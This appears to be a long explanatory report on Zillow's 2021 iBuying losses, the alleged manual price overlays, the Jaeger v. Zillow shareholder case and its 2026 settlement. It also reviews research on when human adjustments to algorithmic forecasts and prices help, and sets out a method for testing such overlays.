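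Former employees also say senior executives knew about the overlays. One recalled a vice president explaining the aims of Project Ketchup on a company call in about February 2021. Another said managers discussed the overlays in at least one company-wide meeting that Barton attended. The former data scientist said he would be very surprised if Barton and Parker, the chief financial officer, hadn't known. These accounts are untested, but if they are true, Zillow's leaders chose to pay more. They may still have believed the homes would resell at a profit. In August, Zillow told investors that it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market", which suggests it was raising offers at least partly to see how many more owners would accept.

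The shareholders also point to the number of homes Zillow bought, which by their count averaged 1,823 a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after. Zillow's lawyers replied that no facts showed the company was creating demand with high offers rather than responding to existing demand.

Much of the growth in Zillow's purchases could have happened without the overlays. The shareholders count the whole second quarter of 2021 as coming after the overlays, although many of the owners who sold to Zillow that quarter must have accepted their offers before the larger increases began. Opendoor had no Project Ketchup, but its purchases also rose, from 3,594 in the first quarter of 2021 to 15,181 in the third. That was a 4.2-fold increase, compared with 5.2-fold for Zillow. The comparison is imperfect because Opendoor may have raised its own offers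 too.

### What happened to Zillow's rivals in 2021

If the market caused the loss, other iBuyers should have suffered in the same months. Opendoor is the best comparison because it was larger than Zillow Offers, bought the same kind of houses in many of the same cities, and also ended September 2021 with far more homes than it had in the spring.

Opendoor's contribution margin, its measure of profit per home, is close to Zillow's unit economics before interest, though the companies calculated them slightly differently.

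| | Zillow Offers | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought, third quarter of 2021 | 9,680 | 15,181 |
| Homes in stock, end of September 2021 | 9,790 | 17,164 |
| Margin per home, second quarter of 2021 | +5.8% | +10.8% |
| Margin per home, fourth quarter of 2021 | −6.2% | +4.0% |
| Write-downs, full year 2021 | $408 million | Under $60 million |

The 2021 slowdown in home price growth didn't force a loss on every large iBuyer. Opendoor held about 75% more homes than Zillow at the time, and still made money on those it resold that autumn.

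The market did hurt margins. Between the second and fourth quarters, Opendoor's margin fell by 6.8 percentage points and Zillow's by 12.0. If the market had affected both companies equally, and nothing else had changed at Opendoor, about 5 points of Zillow's decline would have come from causes specific to Zillow. That estimate is crude, because Opendoor's second-quarter margin was well above its own target, which gave it reason to bid more and accept less profit. Zillow was also selling in a hurry by November, which would have lowered its sale prices whatever it had paid for the homes.

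The smaller iBuyers got through 2021 without a loss on Zillow's scale. Offerpad sold about 6,400 homes that year and reported a small net profit of roughly $6 million. RedfinNow, Redfin's iBuying arm, sold only about 400 homes in the third quarter, too few to show much about the risks of running a business as large as Zillow's.

### What happened when prices fell in 2022

The housing market did not clearly turn down until 2022, when mortgage rates rose from about 3% to about 7%. American house prices fell by about 5% between June 2022 and January 2023, before seasonal adjustment.

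Opendoor bought 14,135 homes in the second quarter of 2022, close to the peak. In the third quarter it wrote down its homes by $573 million and reported a net loss of $928 million. By the fourth quarter its contribution margin was −7.2%, worse than Zillow's a year earlier. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, and Offerpad lost about $149 million. Redfin closed RedfinNow in November 2022, a year after Zillow left the business.

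These losses support Barton's claim that iBuying would have been dangerous at a larger scale. If Zillow had stayed in the business and reached its target of 5,000 homes a month by mid-2022, it would have owned far more houses when prices fell.

Falling home prices don't explain Zillow's loss in 2021, because prices were still rising at the time. Zillow's write-down in the third quarter of that year came to about $31,000 for each home it held at the end of the quarter. That was almost as much as the roughly $34,000 per home that Opendoor wrote down in the third quarter of 2022, when prices were falling.

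Investors also sued Opendoor, in federal court in Arizona in 2022, alleging that its algorithm couldn't adjust to a changing market and that it relied on employees to set prices much more than it had told them. Opendoor settled for $39 million in 2025, so those allegations didn't reach a trial either. If they were true, people were adjusting Opendoor's prices both in 2021, when it made money on its homes, and in 2022, when it didn't. Human involvement alone would then not explain the difference between Opendoor's good year and Zillow's bad one, but the size of the adjustments and how quickly a company removed them might.

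### Why a 5% to 7% overpayment doesn't prove the point

In its 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that Zillow had disclosed overpaying for its homes by 5% to 7% on average, and that this was "approximately the same percentage" as the overlays. The overlays had added about 7% to Zillow's offers, so the similarity looks like strong evidence that they caused the overpayment.

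The first problem is that the 5% to 7% figure probably measures more than overpayment. It appears to come from Barton's forecast on 2 November that Zillow would lose 500 to 700 basis points on the homes it resold in the fourth quarter. That loss includes the costs of repair, holding and sale, and therefore of delays, as well as any fall in a home's price between purchase and resale. An overpayment would be only the difference between what Zillow paid and what the home was worth on the day it made the offer.

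Other causes could have produced the same number. In the earlier example of a $400,000 home, Zillow added no overlay, but prices grew more slowly than it expected and the home sold 60 days late, leaving a shortfall of $25,900, or 6.5%. That example used the highest daily holding cost that seemed defensible, but a lower cost combined with some adverse selection would give a similar result.

There is also no reason to expect the two figures to match, even if the overlays caused the loss. Zillow's original offers in early 2021 were too low. If an offer was 5% below the break-even price, a 7% overlay would produce a loss of about 2%. The overlay would produce a 7% loss only if the original offer was already at the break-even price. Such offers might have become more common over the summer, as growth slowed and the neural Zestimate responded faster to the market, but the match itself doesn't show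 this.

And the former data scientist's averages for the overlays run from 4% to 8%. Many explanations would predict a loss somewhere in that range.

According to the same order, Zillow admitted that it had overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and that it might need to write down as much as $569 million. The $569 million is the third-quarter write-down plus the most Zillow forecast for the fourth. The 18,000 is roughly the total number of homes that Zillow owned or had agreed to buy, so it can't be a count of homes that Zillow had examined and found overpriced. KeyBanc found that about a third of the listed homes had asking prices at or above cost, which suggests that Zillow didn't overpay for all of them.

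### A rough estimate of each cause

The figures allow a rough estimate of what Zillow would have earned without the overlays. It starts from the second-quarter margin of 5.8%, which mostly reflects offers made before the larger increases. It then subtracts the 7% to 8% overlay that the data scientist gave for July, and about 3% for the slowdown in growth from 2% a month in the spring to 1% in the autumn.

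The cost of delay is harder to estimate. If a home sold 60 days late while prices were rising by 0.8% a month, the rise in its value would have covered a holding cost of $100 a day. At $225 a day, the delay would have cost about 2% of an average home's price.

| | With the overlay | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the second quarter of 2021 | +5.8% | +5.8% |
| Overlay | −7% to −8% | 0 |
| Slower price growth | −3% | −3% |
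| Sale delayed by 60 days | 0 to −2% | 0 to −2% |
| Estimated margin | −4.2% to −7.2% | +0.8% to +2.8% |

Zillow's actual result in the fourth quarter, −6.2%, is within the range that includes the overlay. Without the overlay, Zillow would have made a small profit, near the upper guardrail. That is plausible, since Opendoor's margin was 4.0% that quarter.

The estimate also suggests that the overlay alone wouldn't have caused the 6% loss. If prices had kept rising at the spring's pace and repairs had stayed on schedule, Zillow would have lost between 1.2% and 2.2%, which is inside the guardrail or just beyond it. With the slowdown and delays but without the overlay, it would have made a profit.

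This estimate could be wrong in several ways. It relies on one anonymous former employee for the size of the overlay and assumes that every home resold in the fourth quarter had received the full overlay. It leaves out smaller repair deductions and lower fees, which would have made the result worse. It also leaves out the June update to the Zestimate, which may have raised offers separately. Finally, it treats the backlog as unrelated to the overlays. If higher offers brought in more homes than contractors could repair, the overlays also caused part of the cost of delay.

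Even with generous allowances for these errors, the market alone does not easily explain the loss. The evidence fits better with managers overcorrecting a real fault in the forecasts and keeping the higher offers after growth had slowed. That is an inference from company results and untested accounts. Stronger evidence would have to come from Zillow's records for individual homes, including each price before and after the overlay.

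### The course of Jaeger v. Zillow

Jeremy Jaeger's shareholder lawsuit, which covered people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021, might have brought such records into court. The share price fell 32% over two days that November, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2021 | A shareholder sues Zillow in federal court in Seattle |
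| 7 December 2022 | Judge Zilly refuses to dismiss most of the case |
| 23 August 2024 | He certifies the shareholders as a class |
| 26 September 2025 | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upholds his decision |
| 6 January 2026 | The Ninth Circuit refuses to rehear the appeal |
| 5 October 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to take the case |
| 28 October 2026 | Zillow announces a settlement |

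To win a federal securities fraud case, shareholders must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors. They must also prove that the company intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless (scienter), and that the misstatement caused their loss when the truth came out.

Zillow first tried to have the case dismissed. At that stage a judge assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would make a plausible case. Judge Zilly of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington decided in a 2022 order that they would. He reasoned that investors could have understood Zillow's statements about better pricing models to mean that it was automating more of its pricing, when, according to the shareholders, the overlays had made pricing less automated. He also thought that, if the allegations were true, it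 would be "absurd" for senior managers not to have known about a project of that size. Zillow Offers had brought in about 60% of the company's revenue in the quarter before the period covered by the lawsuit.

The judge dismissed only the claims based on an answer that Wacksman, the chief operating officer, gave at an investor conference in September 2021. Wacksman had said that some of the savings on each home were "durable". The judge treated this as a prediction, which American securities law protects unless the speaker knew it was false.

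The next dispute was over whether thousands of shareholders could sue together. They couldn't each prove that they had read and relied on Zillow's statements. Courts deal with this by presuming that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, and that anyone who bought at that price therefore relied indirectly on the company's statements. Zillow could rebut the presumption by showing that its statements hadn't affected the share price.

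Zillow argued that the bad news of October and November didn't match its earlier statements closely enough. In August it had spoken about progress with its models, while the later news concerned a repair backlog, homes listed below cost and the closure. It also argued that Jaeger was the wrong person to represent the class, partly because he had bought 9,000 more shares on 2 November, after some of the bad news was already public. Judge Zilly rejected both arguments in 2024. He held that bad news can correct an earlier statement by revealing the consequences of what the company had concealed.

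A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld Judge Zilly's decision in *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). The panel was reviewing for abuse of discretion, so it asked only whether his findings were illogical, implausible or unsupported by the record. The judges pointed to the contrast between Zillow's August talk of "progress" and its November admission that its pricing error had been far more volatile than it expected. They marked the ruling as non-precedential.

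Zillow then asked the Supreme Court to decide how closely a company's later bad news must match its earlier statements. According to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026), the request's supporters included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Manhattan Institute, which is a conservative think tank, and former officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They feared that a loose standard would encourage lawsuits whenever an optimistic company ran into trouble. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026), shows that the Court refused to hear petition No. 25-1365 on 5 October, a decision that doesn't settle who was right.

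Judge Zilly had set the trial for 13 September 2027. Corso (2026), in *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*, reported that Zillow told the judge of the settlement on 28 October, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court's refusal. Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash and did not admit wrongdoing. It expected insurance to cover about $48 million, so the company itself would pay about $164.5 million.

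The settlement still needs the court's approval. Hagens Berman (2026), the firm that led the case for the shareholders, said it would ask for preliminary approval. Shareholders can then object to the settlement or leave the class before the court decides whether to make it final.

### Zillow's defence, and what the courts left undecided

Zillow denied fraud throughout. When it first asked the court to dismiss the case, it said it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" of Zillow Offers "from day one", according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Its lawyers said in a court filing that it had taken a disclosed business risk that "simply did not work out as the company had hoped", as quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*.

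Zillow also argued that it had never promised accurate pricing. It said that it had spoken only of making progress, which implied that problems remained, and that press and analyst reports had quantified its difficulty in predicting prices on seven occasions without moving the share price. This is a reasonable defence to the charge that Zillow hid a weak forecasting model, but a less convincing one to the charge that it hid the overlays, because an investor could know that house prices were hard to predict without knowing that the company was adding several per cent to its offers.

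Zillow's arguments about the overlays changed during the case. In 2022 it acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly disclosed them or Project Ketchup, but said it had given investors enough information to work out that it was using overlays. On appeal, it stressed that nobody had revealed the "manual overlays" until 9 and 17 November 2021, after the period covered by the lawsuit. That helped its argument that the earlier fall in the share price couldn't have been a reaction to them. The two positions are in tension, though they are compatible if investors could only have guessed at the overlays in August.

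Zillow's argument that overlays were no different from changes to its models deserves more weight than the court could give it. To a seller, an extra 4% is the same whether it comes from a higher growth forecast or a separate addition. Judge Zilly set the argument aside because it contradicted the allegation that people decided on the overlays while the pricing models ran automatically. At that stage of the case he had to accept the allegation as true, and he didn't decide whether it was.

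No court decided whether the model, the managers or the market caused the loss. Judge Zilly ruled in 2024 that other possible reasons for Zillow's October halt should be considered later, when the court examined what had caused the shareholders' losses. The Ninth Circuit likewise distinguished the effect of Zillow's statements on its share price, which mattered for certifying the class, from the proof of causation that shareholders would need at trial.

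Even a trial might not have explained why Zillow lost money on its homes, because the shareholders needed to show that misleading statements had caused the losses on their shares. Zillow could have been liable for hiding overlays even if they were a sensible response to rising prices, and it could have escaped liability for reckless overlays if it had described them honestly. The settlement doesn't establish blame for the losses on the homes either, since Zillow had reasons to settle that were unrelated to the overlays' effect on its margins, including the cost of a trial and the risk of a larger award.

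## When human adjustments to a model's price help, and how to test one

Many companies let staff change a model's forecasts or prices, and some have checked whether the changes helped. The changes helped when staff had information missing from the model's data, but often hurt when staff were optimistic or had their own reasons for wanting a different number. The evidence comes from sales forecasts, car loans, spare parts and clothes. None of it covers what former Zillow employees describe, which is an amount added to most offers in a fast-moving housing market. Their accounts have not been tested at trial.

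### Raising a forecast and lowering one

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. At each company, software forecast each product's sales, then staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met and decided which forecasts to change. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

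Lowering a forecast helped much more than raising one. The figures below for the three manufacturers come from an earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), so the published figures may differ.

| | Forecasts that staff raised | Forecasts that staff lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Average error before the change | 29.1% | 46.9% |
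| Average error after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error before the change | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |
| Changes in the right direction but too large | 32.0% | 25.2% |

When staff raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the average error rose, so a minority of very bad increases outweighed many mildly useful ones. The software's forecasts for these products had typically been about 10% too low, and the increases typically left them about 9% too high. Staff had mostly picked the right products but raised the forecasts by roughly twice as much as they should have. Zillow's managers may have overcorrected in the same way.

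Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, calculated that the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing.

Large changes did better than small ones, probably because a planner who makes a big change wants a good reason for it in case it goes wrong. In the working paper, 74% of the larger increases went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. But larger changes tended to overshoot by more.

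Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) later analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. Planners' changes improved forecasts for only slightly more than half of the products, and increases were again more likely to do harm. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

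A large error in the previous forecast may prompt a planner to adjust the next one, as Fildes and Goodwin (2024) point out in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*. Such an error is worth correcting if its cause is still there, but a planner can easily react to chance. In the 2006 data, when planners had moved a forecast in the wrong direction one month and raised it the next, the increase was wrong 43% of the time, compared with 34% for all increases.

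Sales forecasts are an imperfect guide to house offers, and an upward adjustment doesn't have the same effect in every business. An iBuyer gets more houses by raising its offers, while a shop gets more customers by cutting its prices. Adjustments in the direction expected to bring in more business are probably the ones to be suspicious of.

### Where people had better information

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested human overrides at an American car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020). An algorithm flagged poorly selling parts for removal from each store, and the retailer's buyers rejected more than half of its suggestions. For 12 months the company ignored the buyers' decisions in stores the researchers had chosen at random and followed them in others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

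Stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But for parts new to the market, the buyers' decisions produced over 23% more profit. The algorithm had no sales history for those parts, while the buyers could ask suppliers, who already knew how many were selling because dealers fit them during a car's warranty period. Most parts were older, so the buyers' decisions reduced profit overall.

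A new part is like an unfamiliar market in that past sales are a poor guide to either, though removing a part from a store isn't a pricing decision. The buyers did well because they had another source of information. A manager who has only the same sales data as the model and a feeling that prices will keep rising is in a weaker position.

Car dealers also know things a lender's model doesn't include, such as how eager a customer is to buy. Phillips, Şimşek and van Ryzin (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, studied 2.1 million loan applications that an American car lender had approved. The lender set an interest rate for each loan, and the dealer could then negotiate a different one, up to two percentage points higher. Excluding loans with a manufacturer's promotional rate, dealers raised the rate on about 42% of loans and lowered it on 19%.

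Phillips and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the dealers' changes, because the data did not come from an experiment. They predicted each loan's rate from its recorded details and from the rates on similar loans in other regions, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted rates as the dealer's adjustment. They then modelled how likely customers were to accept different rates. They estimated that profit would have been 9% to 11% lower without the dealers' changes.

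Nearly all of that gain came from the safest borrowers. With the riskiest ones, dealers tended to cut the rate, and the lender would have earned about 2% more if the dealers had left it alone. Phillips and colleagues suggest that dealers gave less weight to the risk of default because they didn't bear it directly.

The dealers were also improving on a poor set of prices. The researchers estimated that the most profitable rates, calculated from the lender's nationwide data, would have raised profit by 20% over what the lender earned. Letting dealers adjust those rates would have added only another 0.65 percentage points. So human adjustments can look valuable because the model is bad, and fixing the model may be the better remedy.

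Central pricing can be bad too. Phillips and colleagues looked at an online lender that allowed no negotiation and estimated that it charged 6.2% on average when 4.9% would have been more profitable. The missed profit was larger than at the lender with dealers.

Other work on pricing by salespeople has produced similar findings. A Canadian study of car loans, described in Smith School of Business' *What Car Loans Can Teach Us About AI*, found that models estimated customers' price sensitivity better than people did, provided the company had rich data. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) modelled each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices, and showed the salespeople the models' recommendations in a field experiment. The recommendations increased profits even though the models lacked the salespeople's private information. The related thesis, *Automation, Decision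 Making and Business to Business Pricing*, still leaves decisions that need human judgement to the salesperson.

### What happened when Zalando blocked its managers' prices

The most direct evidence about prices comes from Zalando, a large European online clothes shop. Its algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country every week. Managers who specialise in one category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a larger one. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested these changes in two randomised experiments.

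| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,000 | 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| What Zalando blocked | Managers' prices that it expected to do badly | All managers' prices |
| Average effect of blocking | Profit rose | Revenue fell, with no significant change in profit |

The managers' good and bad decisions roughly cancelled out in the second experiment. When the researchers separated them, the prices Zalando had expected to do well increased profit. Blocking the ones it had expected to do badly seemed to help again, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

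Zalando screened the managers' prices by comparing the profit margin it predicted at each manager's price with the margin it predicted at the algorithm's price. This screen worked reasonably well in the experiments, but it could fail in a changing market. The predictions presumably come from the company's own models, so if those models don't reflect a change in demand, their predictions will also be wrong for the prices set by a manager who has noticed it. A similar screen at Zillow in early 2021 would probably have rejected every increase, including those that corrected for a growth forecast that was too low.

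The managers may know about a new fashion before it shows up in sales data. But they always set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it. Huelden and colleagues suggest that uniform discounts could reduce profits, though they save managers a lot of work.

There are also good reasons not to let an algorithm set prices unsupervised. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention a textbook that pricing software listed at $23 million and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny. Some small sellers lost up to £100,000. A person can stop mistakes like these without private knowledge of the market.

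### Evidence from uncertain markets

None of these experiments compared results from a boom or a slump with results from calmer times. The nearest evidence is a survey of 181 German engineering companies, which Phillips and colleagues summarise. Companies that gave their salespeople more control over prices did better, especially in uncertain markets. But an older survey of 108 medical equipment suppliers found the lowest sales and profits at the companies that gave salespeople the most control. Surveys like these can't show whether that control affected performance, since a successful company may trust its staff more.

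Economic forecasters have had more success adjusting whole forecasts. Fildes and colleagues say in their working paper that there is substantial evidence that experts can improve statistical forecasts of the economy by allowing for events and changes missing from the model. This supports adjusting a forecast of house price growth when the market changes, but it doesn't show that a company trying to buy homes will adjust it by the right amount.

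A more recent laboratory study, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), examined how human control over pricing algorithms affects market prices. Other experiments had found that these algorithms can raise market prices, but the effect was much smaller, and sometimes reversed, when people could choose whether to use the algorithm. This is useful for competition policy but doesn't show whether a company benefited from the changes its people made.

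### One home, every home, or a target

People at an iBuyer can change a price because they know something about one home, because they think the model is wrong about all homes, or because they want to buy more.

An analyst who adds $5,000 for a new kitchen missing from the records is using private knowledge about one home. Someone can check whether the kitchen exists, and if the analyst is wrong, the company loses about $5,000 on that home. This kind of adjustment also has the best evidence behind it, including the evidence from the retailer's new parts and the loans to safe borrowers. The evidence is weaker where the model has plenty of data on similar cases.

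Adding 4% to every offer is a single judgement about the market, so an error in it doesn't average out over many homes. If the judgement is wrong, 3,000 purchases at Zillow's average price in 2021 cost $46.5 million more than they should.

A uniform change can still be right when the model's prices are too low everywhere. Asking analysts to find the missing amount one house at a time would be slow and erratic. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that people's adjusted forecasts improved after a statistical correction for their usual bias. Such a correction assumes that past errors predict future ones, which may not hold in a changing market. It would have failed if Zillow had used its large winter profit margins to set summer offers.

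If a company changes a model's price to reach a purchasing target rather than to correct an error, evidence that the original price was accurate gives nobody a reason to stop the change. The company may have good reasons to pay for growth, but it should then budget for the extra money as an expense, much like advertising.

Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 article describes a retailer whose staff confused targets with forecasts. When they raised sales forecasts, the average error went from 32% to 65%. They were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks, rather than likely sales, and calling that a forecast too. Their figures may have been sensible for ordering stock, but would have badly misled anyone who took them for expected sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend making the forecast first and then adjusting separately for the costs of being too high or too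 low.

Pay and office politics can have the same effect less openly. The working paper cites a study at one multinational in which 92% of forecasters said that politics influenced their forecasts. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers can sometimes outperform sophisticated models, but colleagues with competing interests can undo the improvement.

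Car loans show how much depends on how dealers are paid. Grunewald, Lanning and colleagues (2020) describe in *Auto Dealer Loan Intermediation* how lenders' contracts give dealers a reason to charge borrowers more. Several banks stopped dealers from changing rates and paid them a fixed percentage of the loan instead. Jiang, Wei and colleagues found in *Designing Dealer Compensation in the Auto Loan Market* that rates then fell for customers with poor credit, but so did the banks' share of those customers. Cheaper loans should normally attract more borrowers, so presumably some dealers steered these customers to lenders that paid the dealers better.

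### Adding an overlay so that it can come off again

The form below shows what a company could record before adding an overlay. The market and all the numbers are invented, except the average home price used to calculate the limit.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Price without the overlay | Stored with every offer |
| Size and place | 4% on offers in Phoenix |
| Reason | Homes have gained one percentage point a month more than forecast since January, and the company expects to hold them for four months |
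| Evidence that would end it | Monthly gains between offer and closing fall back to the forecast rate |
| Expiry date | 60 days from now |
| Offers without the overlay | 10%, chosen at random |
| Limit on purchases | 320 homes |
| Reviewer | A member of the finance staff whose pay doesn't depend on the number of homes bought |

Without the stored price, nobody can compare the two prices afterwards. Every study of forecast changes relied on companies that had kept both the software's forecast and the final one.

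In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record why they changed a forecast, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording the reasons as a first step towards fewer changes in the wrong direction, but they didn't test whether it works.

The reason for an adjustment should also imply its size. In the example, an extra percentage point a month for four months justifies about 4%. If managers want 7%, they have to explain the other 3%, and they may have to admit they want it to win more sellers.

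The company should be able to quickly observe the evidence that would end the overlay. Gains between offer and closing are a reasonable choice because, by one former employee's account, Zillow was already tracking them. Agreeing on the evidence beforehand makes it harder to explain away. No field study described here tested this step.

None of them tested an expiry date either. With an expiry date, the overlay ends unless someone makes a fresh case for it. The argument for one is that people are slow to give up on adjustments that aren't working. In a laboratory experiment described in the working paper, people kept changing forecasts even though a screen showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

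Leaving some offers unadjusted has the strongest support. The car-parts retailer and Zalando both used random assignment to measure how human changes affected profit, and both found effects that averages would have hidden. At the retailer, a policy that lost money overall made money on new parts. But if the overlay is right, random assignment makes the company bid too little for some good homes and lose them. Neighbours may also compare offers and find that one was lower only because of chance.

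The company could avoid that by giving every home in a neighbourhood the same treatment. But home prices in a neighbourhood tend to rise and fall together, so the test would then need many more homes to give a reliable answer.

The limit on purchases depends on how much the company can afford to lose while it waits. If the 4% is entirely unnecessary, it costs about $15,500 on an average home, so a company willing to risk $5 million could buy about 320 homes. The same mistake on all 9,680 homes Zillow bought in the third quarter of 2021 would have cost $150 million.

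Limits on adjustments are common, but there is little evidence about where to set them. Zalando restricts how far its algorithm can move a price from one week to the next. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyse a similar arrangement in theory, where the algorithm's decision must stay within bounds based on an analyst's knowledge. Phillips and colleagues estimate that the two-point limit at the car lender they studied cost it money, because the most profitable rate was usually above the limit. A company has to weigh such losses against protection from a large mistake.

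An independent reviewer makes sense given what happens when people have other incentives, but none of these studies compared decisions with and without one. The reviewer would also have to check whether the adjusted prices are justified. At Zalando, a second group of managers approves discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products, but they check only whether the total discount fits the country's budget, not individual prices. A similar reviewer at an iBuyer might confirm that the company had enough money for an overlay without checking whether the homes were worth the adjusted prices.

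### How many resales it takes

A company doesn't need many resales to detect a large overpayment. Suppose it compares each home's resale price with the price it had planned on, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 7%. Some homes sell for more than planned and some for less, for reasons that have nothing to do with each other. The number of homes it needs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ δ)²

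where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the average overpayment it wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that the test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no overpayment. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test detects an overpayment of size δ four times out of five. For an overpayment of 4%, the answer is just over 24, so the company needs about 25 homes.

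| Average overpayment | Homes needed if σ is 7% | Homes needed if σ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 | 50 |
| 2% | 97 | 197 |
| 1% | 385 | 785 |

Waiting for homes to resell slows detection far more than collecting the sample does. At its pace in the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 25 homes in about six hours, and even a market with one twenty-third of its purchases would have taken less than a week. But those homes would then take three to six months to resell. At 3,200 purchases a month, Zillow would have bought another 9,600 to 19,200 homes in that time.

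This is also why the expiry date in the example comes before most of the resale results. After 60 days the reviewer would have to rely on quicker but less reliable evidence, such as the gains between offer and closing and the asking prices of the first homes listed. If that evidence is unclear, it is safer to let the overlay expire and wait.

The figure of 25 is also right only if the homes' errors are independent, but homes in the same city share any error in the forecast for that city. Suppose that the forecast for a city is typically off by 2%, in addition to the 7% scatter of individual homes. To detect an overpayment of 4% with the same reliability, the company needs the standard error of the average to be about 1.4%. With homes from one city, the standard error can't fall below 2%, even if the company resells 10,000 of them.

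Testing in more cities would help. Twelve homes in each of four cities would be enough if the cities' forecast errors were independent and the company knew their typical size. But a national slowdown like the one in 2021 affects many cities at once, so Zillow would have learned less from four cities than this calculation implies.

The offers without an overlay solve part of this problem. If the company compares homes it bought with and without the overlay in the same city and the same weeks, an error in the city's forecast affects both groups and cancels out. If nine in ten purchases have the overlay, the company would need about 240 resales with it and 27 without it to detect a difference of four percentage points.

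A 4% overlay won't necessarily make a four-point difference, though, because it also changes which owners accept. In the earlier example, where valuation errors had a standard deviation of 5% and every owner knew what her home was worth, the company overpaid by 4.0% per home with no overlay. A 4% overlay raises that to only 5.8%, because the extra purchases include homes the company had been undervaluing. Detecting that 1.8-point difference would take roughly 125 resales without the overlay and 1,125 with it. The company could combine several cities to reach those numbers, as long as it made each comparison within one city.

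The test should also measure the average gain or loss per offer made, counting each refused offer as zero. In the same example, the overpayment per offer rises from 2.0% to 4.6%, which better reflects the overlay's cost because it includes the extra homes bought.

Homes that sell quickly are more likely to be the ones the company priced well, so a test that stops at the first 25 resales would tend to miss an overpayment. The company can reduce this bias by following every home it bought in a given week and counting the unsold ones at their current asking prices.
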